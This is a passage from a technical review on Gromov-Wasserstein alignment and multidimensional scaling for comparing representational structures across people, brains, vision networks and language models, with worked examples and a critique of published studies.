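Drawing two agents' items on one map requires an alignment, because without one there are no distances between one agent's items and the other's. If the correspondence between items is known, the simplest way is to map each agent separately and then align the two maps by the Procrustes method.

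Without a known correspondence, one can use the GW coupling instead, but the overlay is only as good as the coupling. In the four-photo example, a GW search may match cat with car and dog with truck. The two maps would then fit perfectly, even though one network's cat would lie on top of the other's car.

Chen and colleagues search for the maps and the matching together. Their method, Joint MDS, minimises

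$$\text{stress}(z)+\text{stress}(z')+2\lambda\sum_{i,k}\Gamma_{ik}\,\|Rz_i-z'_k\|^2,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the positions of the two agents' items, $R$ is a rotation or reflection, and each stress is an average over pairs. The algorithm alternates between two problems. With the positions fixed, it looks for the best coupling and rotation, which is the Procrustes–Wasserstein problem from earlier. With the coupling fixed, it adjusts the positions by SMACOF, treating matched items as pairs that should be at distance zero.

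Alignment can be much less accurate in two dimensions than in more. Chen and colleagues aligned two collections of handwritten digits, trained a classifier on one and applied it to the other. After alignment in 16 dimensions, the classifier was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 43.1% for a method based on entropic GW. After alignment in two dimensions, its accuracy was 15.0%, not much better than guessing among ten digits. Aligning agents in many dimensions is therefore safer, with the result reduced to two dimensions only for the drawing.

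Even two-dimensional alignment can work on simpler data. For two noisy, high-dimensional versions of a Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet), about 1% of the points in one version lay closer to a given point in the other than its true counterpart did, compared with 50% for random placement. For single cells measured with two techniques, the figure was about 17%.

Overlap on a joint map is weak evidence of shared structure, since the last term of the objective pulls matched items together. Agents A and C have different shapes, but as $\lambda$ grows, Joint MDS draws both as the same triangle with sides 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The difference between them then appears only in the stress. A joint map should therefore come with each agent's stress and the value of $\lambda$.

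### Replacing stress with GW distance

*A dimensionality reduction technique based on the Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (Eufrazio, Montesuma and Cavalcante, 2025) uses GW to draw the map itself. Its method, GW-MDS, starts with points that are not assigned to particular items and looks for positions that minimise the GW distance between the points and the original items. In each round, it computes a coupling between items and points, then moves the points slightly in a direction that reduces this distance.

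At the end, the seventh point on the map need not stand for the seventh item. To recover the names, the method places each item at the average of the points it is coupled with, weighted by the coupling:

$$\tilde z_i=\frac{1}{p_i}\sum_k\Gamma_{ik}\,z_k.$$

A sharp coupling puts each item at its own point, while a blurred one pulls the items towards the middle. A completely even coupling would put them all in the same place.

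GW-MDS is closer to ordinary MDS than it looks. If the coupling matches every item with its own point, the GW sum is the stress times $2/n^2$. With equal weights and Euclidean distances, renaming the points according to an optimal one-to-one matching gives a map whose stress is just as low. The two methods therefore have the same best maps, and any difference in their results comes from where each search stops. This fits the reported correlations between original distances and map distances:

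| Data | Stress-minimising MDS | GW-MDS |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.643 | 0.646 |
| Faces | 0.897 | 0.904 |
| Points on a sphere | 0.781 | 0.826 |
| Möbius strip | 0.952 | 0.947 |

GW-MDS is a distinct method when the map has fewer points than there are items, or when the distances are not Euclidean. It also extends to several tables for the same items, such as those from different layers of a network. *Structure-Preserving Multi-View Embedding Using Gromov-Wasserstein Optimal Transport* (Eufrazio, Montesuma and Cavalcante, 2026) presents two ways to do this. One averages the tables first, and the other fits one set of points with a separate coupling to each table. Averaging takes less computation, but one badly distorted table can spoil the result.

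Training a neural network to draw the map by minimising GW alone can work poorly, because GW does not use the items' names. Eufrazio, Montesuma and Cavalcante (2026), in *Gromov–Wasserstein Distillation for Inductive Multi-View Embedding*, tried this on points from an S-shaped surface, with distances measured along the surface. On new points, the correlation between the true distances and those on the map was 0.71. It rose to 0.998 when they trained the same network to reproduce the averaged positions $\tilde z_i$ from GW-MDS. They attribute the difference to the matching, since a network can achieve a low GW value even if it swaps the positions of items.

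The same paper includes a trajectory of 1,000 snapshots from a simulation of an aspirin molecule. Each snapshot is described by the distances between atoms and the forces on them. With straight-line distances, the best of four methods reached a correlation of only 0.47. A path drawn on such a map could look smooth and still misrepresent which moments resemble each other.

### Distances that do not fit on a flat page

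Some distance tables cannot fit in two dimensions. If an agent places ten items at equal distances from one another, classical MDS gives nine equal eigenvalues, so two axes keep only 2/9 (22%) of their total. The map will still show some items close together and others far apart.

Other tables do not fit in a Euclidean space of any dimension. For example, four rooms around a courtyard might each be one step from the next and two steps from the room opposite. These distances obey the triangle inequality. But in Euclidean space, if two opposite rooms are two steps apart, any room one step from both must lie at their midpoint. The other two rooms would then both lie at that point, although they are also two steps apart. Classical MDS gives eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and −1. It scales each axis by the square root of its eigenvalue, and −1 has no real square root, so it drops that axis and draws a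 square on which neighbouring rooms are 1.41 apart instead of 1. The usual percentage also exceeds 100%, because the two axes kept have eigenvalues summing to 4 while all four sum to 3, which gives 133%.

GW distances obey the triangle inequality too, but as the rooms example shows, this does not make them Euclidean. Cosine distances can also give negative eigenvalues. Taking the square root of each cosine distance first fixes this, because this root is proportional to the Euclidean distance between the vectors scaled to length 1.

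We can also draw on a different surface. The four rooms fit perfectly on a circle if we measure distance along its edge. *Generalized Dimension Reduction Using Semi-Relaxed Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (Clark, Needham and Weighill, 2025) uses a version of GW to map plans for dividing US states into two congressional districts onto a circle, where typical plans and outliers become visible. *Joint Metric Space Embedding by Unbalanced OT with Gromov–Wasserstein Marginal Penalization* (Beier, Piening and colleagues, 2025) similarly maps two datasets at once onto a plane, a sphere or a torus. This method fixes the possible positions and looks for the weight at each, whereas Joint MDS moves points of fixed weight.

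### Arches from smooth change

Many maps show a curved path, like an arch or horseshoe, which can appear even if the agent never changed direction. Diaconis and colleagues studied this effect in votes from the 2005 US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of 401 members disagreed over 669 votes, and MDS produced two horseshoes, one for each party. To explain the shape, they analysed an idealised legislature whose members stand at equal intervals on a line from left to right. If all the distances are accurate, classical MDS returns a straight line. If the dissimilarity levels off as the distance $d$ between members grows, as $1-e^{-d}$ does, the line bends into a horseshoe, even though the members still differ only in their position from left to right.

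Trajectories can bend even when all the distances are accurate. In a space with very many dimensions, random steps are almost perpendicular to each other, so the squared distance between the states at times $s$ and $t$ grows in proportion to $|s-t|$. For a walk of $n$ steps, double-centring this table gives axes on which the position at time $t$ is proportional to

$$\frac1k\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi kt}{n}\right),\qquad k=1,2,3,\dots$$

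Since $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, so the map shows a parabola. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives these curves for PCA. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched them closely.

For a random walk, the first two axes keep about 61% and 15% of the variance, so a map that keeps 76% can still show an arch produced by chance. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn more generally that the most intuitive reading of such a picture need not be the right one. The distances from the starting state in the original table can help check whether the agent really turned back. They fall if it did, whereas in a random walk they keep growing, roughly as $\sqrt t$.

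### Putting time back into the comparison

GW ignores the order of states in a trajectory. If one agent passes through positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another through 0, 3 and 1, the GW distance between their trajectories is zero because both visit the same positions. Several modifications can make the distance depend on order.

The simplest way to account for order is to use fused GW with time as a feature. *Aligning Time Series on Incomparable Spaces* (Cohen, Luise and colleagues, 2020) mentions this possibility. Let the feature cost $M_{ik}$ be the squared difference between the times of two states. In the example, the matching that preserves all the distances pairs the second state of each agent with the third state of the other, which gives a feature cost of 2/3. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the total is 1/3, so it now reflects the difference in order. This approach assumes that the two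 agents move at a similar pace, or that the analyst has rescaled their times.

Cohen and colleagues' own method, Gromov dynamic time warping, does not need a common pace. It minimises the GW sum,

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_{k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2A_{ik}A_{jl},$$

but replaces the coupling with a table $A$ of zeros and ones. The ones must form a path from the pair of first states to the pair of last states, and each move goes forward by one state in either trajectory or in both. One agent can therefore linger while the other moves on, but neither can go back. For the two agents above, the minimum is 16 instead of 0.

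The measure does not always detect a reversal. If one agent visits 0, 1 and 2 and another visits 2, 1 and 0, a reflection maps each state onto the one the other agent visits at the same time, so the measure is zero. It also violates the triangle inequality in general, so multidimensional scaling is likely to produce negative eigenvalues when applied to it. The algorithm for computing it resembles conditional gradient for GW and has no proof of convergence, though it usually converged within a few iterations in a simple test. *Self-Similarity Based Time Warping* (2017) earlier proposed a related method that also needs only the distances within each trajectory.

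Noise raises a further problem, because the same agent may take a different path on each run, and averaging the runs can remove the information that matters. *Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances* (Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two neurons whose activity starts at zero and ends at a random value. One neuron makes a tiny move at the first step that already determines its final value, while the other stays at zero until the end. Their average paths are identical, and as the early move shrinks, the Wasserstein distance between their paths goes to zero.

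The proposed measure, causal optimal transport distance, matches whole paths but does not let the matching use information from the future. In this example, it stays large no matter how small the early move is. Like Procrustes, it also searches for the best rotation between the two systems.

One experiment applied the method to two versions of an image generator, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, with ten prompts such as "bird" and "car". The distances between average paths showed no clear structure. The causal distances were smaller between runs with the same prompt than between runs with different prompts, and looked much the same for both versions of the generator. A simpler measure that compares the average and the variation at each time step separately also produced this pattern, so the experiment does not show that the causal condition was necessary. The method uses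 only means and covariances, and estimating these can take many runs.

### What to ask of a published map

A figure of this kind should come with enough information to answer these questions:

- Which distance and which normalisation went into the table, and does the pattern survive another reasonable choice?
- How much do the axes keep, and how large are the negative eigenvalues? For a stress-based map, what is the stress, and did several starts give the same picture?
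- How do the distances on the map compare with the original ones? A scatter plot of one against the other shows which range of distances the map distorts.
- Did the analyst fit all the points together? If not, what aligned the maps, and did the alignment use known labels or a coupling that could be wrong?
- Do both axes have the same scale, and did the analyst choose the viewing direction to separate the groups?
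- What would a random walk with the same number and size of steps look like?
- How much do the paths vary across repeated runs and separately trained copies?
- Does the main claim, such as "these two agents converged", also hold for the distances in the original table?

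## Comparing people, brains and models without matching the items in advance

Psychologists and neuroscientists mostly use GW distance on agents that responded to the same stimuli. They run the solver without the known correspondence, then use that correspondence to calculate the matching rate. All but one of the main studies below come from Masafumi Oizumi's group at the University of Tokyo, so they share software and conventions. Few other groups have checked the findings.

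Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, list four outcomes that can occur when the RSA correlation is high. Every item may match itself, or some items may be swapped, such as an apple and a peach. Items may match only within their category, so that an apple matches a fruit, but not necessarily the apple. Finally, all the matches may shift consistently, which can happen when the items form a symmetric shape such as a circle.

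### Ninety-three colours

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) collected judgements online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people. In each trial, participants saw two coloured circles for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked. Of 548 volunteers who described themselves as colour-blind, the researchers kept only those whose answers fitted red-green colour blindness on an online Ishihara test, which hides numbers among coloured dots.

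The 93 colours form 4,371 pairs, including each colour with itself, but no participant rated more than 162 of them. Kawakita and colleagues therefore pooled the ratings of 128 randomly chosen people at a time. They fitted points in 20 dimensions to each group's ratings and used the distances between the points as the dissimilarity matrix. For each comparison they drew 20 pairs of groups, ran the entropic solver 200 times on each, and kept the coupling with the lowest GW value.

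| Groups compared | RSA correlation (one pair of groups) | Right colour has the largest weight | Right colour in the top 3 | Right colour in the top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 0 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The matching between typical and colour-blind groups is barely better than chance, despite a correlation of 0.66, which would normally count as substantial agreement. Noisy ratings or a very symmetric colour space among colour-blind people can't explain this, because colour-blind groups match each other well. The GW values were also consistently higher between the two populations than within either.

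Kawakita and colleagues think the cause of the low matching rate is probably local. Reddish and greenish colours lie close together for colour-blind participants and far apart for typical viewers, but the overall arrangement is similar. Because how well each match fits depends on all the others, a change in one region can spoil the matching elsewhere. A matching rate of 3.8% therefore doesn't mean that 96% of the colours stand in different relations. In the researchers' simulations, pairs of structures with correlations of about 0.7 had matching rates ranging from chance to nearly perfect.

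The procedure differed slightly between the populations. Typical viewers answered on a scale from 0 to 7, while colour-blind participants used one from −4 to 4 with no zero. The circles also appeared in somewhat different positions. These differences are unlikely to explain a drop from 51% to 3.8%, but using the same procedure for everyone would have ruled that out.

### Natural scenes in the brains of mice and people

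Takeda and colleagues applied the same approach to brain recordings. The mouse data came from Neuropixels probes, which record many neurons at once, in mice viewing 118 photographs of natural scenes. They averaged dissimilarity matrices over 16 mice to make a "pseudo-mouse" and compared it with a second pseudo-mouse made from other mice. They repeated this for ten divisions of the animals.

When they compared the same area in both pseudo-mice, the average matching rate in six areas of the visual cortex ranged from 47% to 100%, where chance is 0.85%. In the primary visual cortex it was 93.6%. Distances between activity patterns were therefore enough to identify most photographs. The results for other comparisons show how loosely the matching rate follows the RSA correlation:

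| Areas compared across pseudo-mice | RSA correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anteromedial with anterolateral visual cortex | 0.77 | 89.4% |
| Lateral visual cortex with itself | about 0.7 | 47.4% |
| Primary with lateral visual cortex | 0.53 | 2.2% |
| Visual thalamus with itself | about 0.4 | 2.8% |
| Hippocampus (area CA1) with itself | about 0 | 0.8% |

The thalamus result is puzzling because this part of the thalamus projects strongly to the primary visual cortex, where matching works very well. Takeda and colleagues leave the cause open. Noisy measurements may be the cause, since two averages for the same area have a correlation of only 0.4.

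The two measures also relate the areas differently. In RSA, distance from the higher visual areas increases gradually from the rostrolateral area to the primary visual cortex to the thalamus, an order close to the known visual hierarchy. The primary and rostrolateral areas each have low matching rates with the other areas, while several pairs of higher areas match at rates above 50%.

The human data came from functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through blood flow. Takeda and colleagues split eight people into two groups of four and compared the groups' responses to 515 scenes. The third column of numbers below, calculated from their results, gives the category matching rate expected if every wrongly matched scene landed in a random category.

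| Brain region | Matching rate | Category matching rate | Expected if errors are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 (primary visual cortex) | 21% | 37% | 36% |
| V2 | 20% | 38% | 35% |
| V3 | 7.2% | 29% | 25% |
| Posterior ventral temporal cortex | 11% | 41% | 28% |
| Anterior ventral temporal cortex | 11% | 42% | 28% |
| Parahippocampal place area | 6.2% | 34% | 24% |
| Occipital place area | 4.8% | 30% | 23% |
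| Retrosplenial cortex | 0.5% | 20% | 19% |
| Medial temporal lobe | 0.5% | 20% | 19% |
| Chance | 0.2% | 18.7% | |

In V1, almost all the category matches are either exact scene matches or hits expected by chance among the errors, so when the search picks the wrong scene, that scene's category is close to random. In the ventral temporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects, the search matches only half as many individual scenes, but its errors often stay within the category. Takeda and colleagues add that other errors tend to pair scenes from related categories, such as dining tables and chairs. The similar category rates of 37% and 41% therefore reflect different kinds of agreement.

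Takeda and colleagues report a moderate RSA correlation across people for the retrosplenial cortex, so their conclusion that it has no common structure is too strong. A matching rate at chance shows only that the shared structure is too weak, or too noisily measured, to identify scenes. In that case the matching rate can't distinguish one region from another, but RSA still can. When they compared different human brain regions with each other, RSA clearly separated the early visual areas from the higher ones, while the matching rates for single scenes showed no clear pattern.

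Matching without labels could also help translate one person's brain activity into another's. Methods for doing this usually require both people to have seen the same stimuli, but *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* points out that such data are often unavailable. *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another* proposes first matching the items by their similarity relations, then learning the translation from the matched items.

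### Colour similarity in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) compared human judgements of the 93 colours with ratings from the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study was an early test of whether a system trained largely on text could reproduce a perceptual structure. The models received each colour as a hex code, a string of characters that specifies its red, green and blue components.

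According to a reader's notes on the study, GPT-4 matched typical viewers on 85 of the 93 colours (91.4%) and GPT-3.5 on 11 (11.8%).

The comparison also included two standard colour spaces, RGB, which uses the components in the hex code directly, and LAB, which is meant to approximate perceived differences. Both correlated fairly well with the human judgements but matched them poorly, so simple arithmetic on the codes would not explain GPT-4's result. The model may have drawn on the many descriptions of colour in its training text, in which case the agreement comes from people's reports about colour and the model didn't arrive at the structure independently.

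GPT-4's 91.4% is higher than the 51% between groups of typical viewers in the 2025 study, but the ratings from both human groups had sampling noise because only about five people had rated each pair of colours. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 resembles people more than people resemble each other.

### Objects in image networks

*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares people with 24 trained image networks and three untrained designs. The human data are 4.7 million judgements in which a participant saw photographs of three objects from a set of 1,854 and picked the odd one out. The researchers used these choices to fit a vector to each object, then compared the resulting dissimilarities between objects with those in each network's final layer.

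The networks were trained in different ways. Supervised networks learn to predict a label for each image. Self-supervised networks learn from images alone. Contrastive ones learn to give two altered versions of the same image similar vectors, and masked-modelling ones learn to fill in hidden patches. CLIP networks learn which caption belongs to which image.

| Training | Typical RSA correlation | Matching rate, best networks | Category matching rate, best networks |
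|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.5 | about 20% | about 50% |
| Supervised | 0.4 | about 10% | above 40% |
| Contrastive, then labels | 0.45 | about 10% | above 40% |
| Contrastive only | 0.4 | chance | about 15% (chance) |
| Masked modelling only | 0.1 | chance | about 15% (chance) |

The matching separates supervised from contrastive networks, which RSA barely does. One CLIP network matched 26.2% of the objects, and many of its errors were matches to objects with related meanings. SimCLRv2, a contrastive network, matched none.

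When the researchers clustered each network's vectors, the contrastive networks' clusters nevertheless agreed with human categories about as well as the supervised networks' did. The category matching was probably poor because a search without labels must also find which of the network's clusters corresponds to which human category. If a network groups animals together and foods together but places the groups at different distances from the other items than people do, the search may match animals with foods.

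The researchers attribute the matching of single objects to linguistic information. Their best-controlled evidence is that adding labels to SimCLRv2 raised some versions from chance to about 10%, without changing the design or the set of images. A large amount of data alone does not seem to be enough, because a self-supervised network trained on a billion images also failed. However, a supervised network receives its labels as class numbers, not as words, so the benefit may come from learning to distinguish kinds of object, which captions and labels both encourage.

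The results also vary a lot among networks of the same type. Even among networks trained with labels or captions, most are near chance in the solution with the lowest GW value. To reduce the influence of an unlucky search, the researchers report the highest matching rate among the 500 runs for each network. By that measure, most supervised and CLIP networks reach about 10%, while the best self-supervised one reaches 1.46%. Contrastive networks reach a category matching rate of about 25%, higher than that of the untrained networks.

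The rates show that the solver found better matchings, but that the GW value didn't distinguish them from worse ones. They aren't evidence that the matching can be recovered from structure alone, because these runs were selected using the true labels.

### Emotions evoked by video clips

In the comparison of people and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 550 clips, described earlier, Asanuma and colleagues found an RSA correlation of 0.86 between the two halves of the human data and 0.56 between people and Gemini. From the first comparison to the second, the matching rate dropped much more steeply than the correlation, while the category matching rate dropped less.

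They repeated the test on a second collection of about 2,200 silent clips, each around five seconds long. For each clip, between 9 and 17 people had chosen which of 34 emotions it evoked. The three models this time were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Molmo-7B-D, a smaller model with openly available weights.

| Compared with people | RSA correlation | Matching rate | Category matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
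| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.56 | 1.7% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 0.8% | 46% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.23 | 0.3% | 20% |
| Shuffled human ratings | about 0 | 0.2% | 16% |

Gemini and GPT-4.1 clearly share a coarse arrangement of emotions with people, but they place few individual clips where people do. It is hard to judge how much of this gap is due to the models. The published ratings are averages over all viewers, so Asanuma and colleagues couldn't measure how well two groups of people would match on these clips. The other two models were also at a disadvantage to Gemini, because they received six still frames while Gemini received the whole video.

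The clips on which Gemini's ratings agreed least with people's suggest that some of its errors come from difficulty following events across frames. In one, a player tries to high-five a teammate, who ignores the gesture. Viewers mostly reported awkwardness, but Gemini predicted interest and admiration. In another, someone on a sled narrowly avoids a car. Viewers reported relief, but Gemini's strongest prediction was amusement. Gemini did much better on clips where a single frame is enough to identify the emotion, such as one of a needle piercing skin.

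### Materials seen and described

Liao and colleagues compared two tasks done by the same people. An image generator produced 72 pictures of objects made of soap, rock, the soft plastic of squishy toys, or a blend halfway between two of these materials. Sixteen participants arranged the pictures on a screen so that similar materials lay close together. They also described each picture in their own words, covering the material's name, colour, optical and mechanical properties, and surface texture. A language model turned the descriptions into vectors, which gave a second dissimilarity matrix for each person.

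Within individuals, the rank correlation between the visual and verbal matrices ranged from 0.09 to 0.53. When the matrices were averaged over all participants, the correlation was 0.74, and both showed the same three clusters: soap-like, rock-like and squishy. GW matched the two structures at the level of categories but found differences between individual images, especially among the blends. People who see a blend of soap and rock may notice subtle differences that their words don't convey. Some of the mismatch could also come from the language model, which may assign similar vectors to descriptions that meant different things to the person who wrote them.

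### What group averages can hide

In Liao and colleagues' study, the averaged matrices correlate more strongly than any single participant's two matrices do. Averaging cancels both random error and real differences between people, and the higher correlation doesn't show how much of each averaging removed. Liao and colleagues found that participants differed more in their visual judgements than in their descriptions.

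The colour and brain studies had to average across individuals. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals reliably would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person, almost as many as there are pairs of colours. Takeda and colleagues found that matching individual mice or people gave statistically unreliable results. RSA can work with less data because it doesn't have to find which items correspond. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* uses RSA to compare individual participants from the same set of human brain scans.

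Two random groups from one population can match perfectly even if its members differ. In the earlier example, one viewer's distances were 1 from red to orange, 4 from orange to blue and 5 from red to blue, and the other viewer had red and blue swapped. If 30% of a population resembles the second viewer, the average distance is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 from red to orange, 3.1 from orange to blue and 5 from red to blue. Two large random groups will both have nearly these averages, so the search will match every colour with itself, and the result won't show that a minority has red and blue swapped.

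A high matching rate between random groups therefore shows that the average structure is measured reliably and isn't too symmetric to match, but not that individuals share it. The same applies to the pseudo-mice and the two groups of brain scans. Comparing typical with colour-blind groups is more informative because those groups differ by design, although each average may still hide variation within its group.

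There is some evidence of such variation for colour. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers fitted a separate three-dimensional map of 58 colours to each participant's judgements. These maps had a significant advantage in predicting the same participant's judgements on new comparisons.

Averaging also affects comparisons with models, because a network could resemble the human average more closely than any person does.

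### Does equal structure mean equal experience?

Whether the colour results bear on the old question about inverted colours depends partly on what one thinks an experience is. Fleming and Shea (2024) discuss the quality space hypothesis, according to which people experience a sensory state in relation to other possible states, so that they experience red as more like orange and less like green or blue. If these relations were all there is to experiencing red, two people with the same relations among their colour experiences would experience red in the same way. Someone who believes that experiences also have a quality apart from any relations can accept every matching rate in this section and still doubt that other people see red as they do.

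The 2024 workshop version of the colour study, *Is My "red" Your "red"?*, went further than the data allow. Its abstract concluded that one typical viewer's red "is indeed another color-neurotypical's 'red'". In an open review of an earlier version, Ali Moharramipour and Hakwan Lau objected that equal similarity structure does not show equal experience. The researchers answered in *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023* by separating two propositions:

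- If two people have the same similarity relations, they have the same experiences. The researchers say that they do not claim this.
- If two people have the same experiences, they have the same similarity relations. The researchers assume this.

In their view, a matching structure is necessary but not sufficient for shared experience. The 2025 paper therefore calls one typical viewer's red "relationally equivalent" to another's. It also cites the GPT-4 result to warn that a match between a language model's structure and the human one is not evidence that the model is conscious.

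The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, makes the same point about language models. He attributes to the researchers the hypothesis that people with the same overall structure have identical experiences, which they disown in their reply. He argues that if someone saw red differently, every other colour would have to differ too, and the structure could still be the same, so comparing structures could not detect the difference.

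This settles the objection for the positive result, but the second proposition can also be disputed. The researchers need it to infer from the failed matching that typical and colour-blind people experience colours differently. It links experiences to similarity relations, but the experiment measures judgements. Moharramipour, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Is subjective perceptual similarity metacognitive?* that when two stimuli differ in several ways, it isn't well defined which features a person should compare. Two people with identical experiences might give different ratings because one attends more to hue and the other to brightness. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may include knowledge about colours as well as how the colours look, and describe their matrices as approximations.

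The participants with red-green colour blindness also failed to see numbers that typical viewers can see, which is independent evidence of a difference. The inference would be much weaker for two people whose ratings don't match but who pass every such test.

The matching between typical groups bears on one premise of the inverted-spectrum argument, that colour experience has an axis of symmetry. If flipping the colours along some axis preserved all the distances, the search would often return the flipped matching. Instead, the right colour was among the top five 94% of the time. But the asymmetry could come from the choice of 93 colours, since a flip cannot fit well if the set has no colour at the mirrored position. Repeating the test with a set chosen to be as symmetric as possible would help show whether the asymmetry comes from colour experience or from the choice of colours.

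## What has been found in language and vision models

A language model can answer thousands of prompts, far more than one person could judge, so studies can compare individual models rather than pooling participants as the colour studies had to.

### Thirty-two language models compared by their answers

Qiao, Ding and Fan, in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave the same 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The models were released between 2019 (GPT-2) and early 2026. The prompts came from 13 public benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and other subjects. Each model answered each prompt once, and an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turned every answer into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The researchers then compared the models in three ways.

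- **Mean distance:** the Euclidean distance between two models' answers to the same prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- **Compressed distance:** a single number that summarises the 10,000 per-prompt distances between two models. It is their position along the direction in which such lists vary most.
- **GW:** the squared GW value, from cosine distances between each model's own answers. The solver does not know which answers belong to the same prompt. Full tables for 10,000 prompts would take too much computation, so all models use the same random sample of 256.

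| Distance | Models whose nearest neighbour is from the same family | Rank correlation with the mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21 of 32 | 1 |
| Compressed | 17 of 32 | 0.92 |
| GW | 14 of 32 | 0.77 |

Chance would produce about 5 of 32, given the sizes of the families. Models therefore resemble others in their family under all three distances, but least under GW, where Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs with Qwen3.7-Max and a Claude Opus model pairs with GPT-5.2. Qiao and colleagues attribute the difference to GW not using the prompts. The smaller sample and local minima could also contribute. Computing the mean distance on the same 256 prompts would show how much the sample matters.

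A low GW value between two of these models is weak evidence of detailed agreement. Any competent model answers a programming prompt with code and a history question with prose, so the models share that coarse arrangement even if they differ in other ways. The study reports only GW values, not a matching rate, which would show whether individual answers also occupy corresponding places.

Models released later tend to be closer on average to models from other families. The correlation with release date is −0.52 for the mean distance, and the trend also appears under the other two distances. However, the sample could produce some of this trend without any convergence. GPT-2 is the oldest model by almost four years and by far the most distant from the others, at 88.5 on average, while the closest pair is 6.8 apart. Of the 32 models, 22 date from 2025 or later, so recent models have many more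 contemporaries in the sample than old ones do. If all the families drifted in the same direction and stayed equally far apart, the old models would still be further from the rest. Comparing each model only with others released at about the same time would be a better test of convergence.

The GW trend may also arise because the answers of several recent reasoning models lie closer together than those of some earlier models, and this closeness alone tends to lower GW values.

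The study's main map applies multidimensional scaling (MDS) to the mean distances, so each point is a whole model. GPT-2 lies far from everything else, the families form loose clusters, and the paths from each family's oldest to its latest release run inwards. But the rings on the map are centred on the average position of the latest releases, so a drift shared by all families would also look like inward movement.

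The study compares the models' written answers, which one embedding model turned into vectors, and does not test the models' hidden representations. Two models that wrote identical answers would have a distance of zero, even if they worked very differently inside. The researchers repeated the mean-distance analysis with three other embedding models, one of them 73 times smaller. The new distances correlated with the originals at 0.92 to 0.93, and GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-72B were again the outliers. The results therefore don't depend on using a Qwen model to encode the answers, but all four embedding models received only text.

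Qiao and colleagues also prove a condition under which two models must answer alike. Measure the difference between two models on a prompt by the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of answers. Averaged over prompts, this difference is at most

$$\eta+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa'\varepsilon'}{2}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the average difference between the answer distributions that the two models were supposed to learn, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ measure how far each model is from its own target distribution. The factors $\kappa$ and $\kappa'$ are large if some test prompts are much rarer in training than in the test. The bound doesn't depend on architecture or hidden layers, so outputs can converge while representations stay different. The networks of Braun and colleagues, whose hidden points form the shape of an elephant, are an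 extreme example.

### From word translation to matching images with words

Researchers first tried matching learned vectors without labels on word embeddings, which place words with similar uses close together. The arrangement is similar enough across languages that a program can look for a dictionary without translated examples. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this with GW, matching the distances among one language's words to those among another's. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) describes two other approaches from the same period. One trained a map between the languages' embeddings until a second network could no longer distinguish mapped embeddings from real ones. The other searched for a rotation and a matching together, as in Procrustes–Wasserstein distance.

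Images and words are a harder case, because the two networks learn from different kinds of data. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, took $N$ classes, such as cat, dog and aeroplane. For each class, they averaged an image network's vectors for many photos and a language model's vectors for several phrases naming the class. Let $X_{ij}$ be the distance between the average image vectors of classes $i$ and $j$, and $Y_{ij}$ the corresponding distance for text. They then looked for the reordering $\pi$ of the text classes that minimises

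$$\sum_{i,j}\left(X_{ij}-Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2 .$$

This is a quadratic assignment problem. Because the classes have equal weight and the distances are Euclidean, its minimum equals the squared GW distance up to a constant factor.

Ten classes have about 3.6 million possible matchings, so a computer can check them all. The researchers tested more than 30 image networks and 27 language models on two sets of photos with the same ten classes. Most combinations matched more classes correctly than the 10% expected by chance. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, did best on average. In the combinations they highlight, it reached 80% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos, and 100% on CINIC-10, where they used sharper photos. How a network was trained mattered more than its size.

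They also compared programs for finding the best matching, using ten classes from CIFAR-10:

| Program | Classes matched correctly | Runs that found the best matching |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 6.5% | 0% |
| Entropic GW | 33.5% | 0% |
| FAQ, a local search | 38% | 0% |
| MPOpt, from computer vision | 94% | 90% |
| Gurobi, a commercial solver | 100% | 100% |
| Schnaus and colleagues' solver | 100% | 100% |

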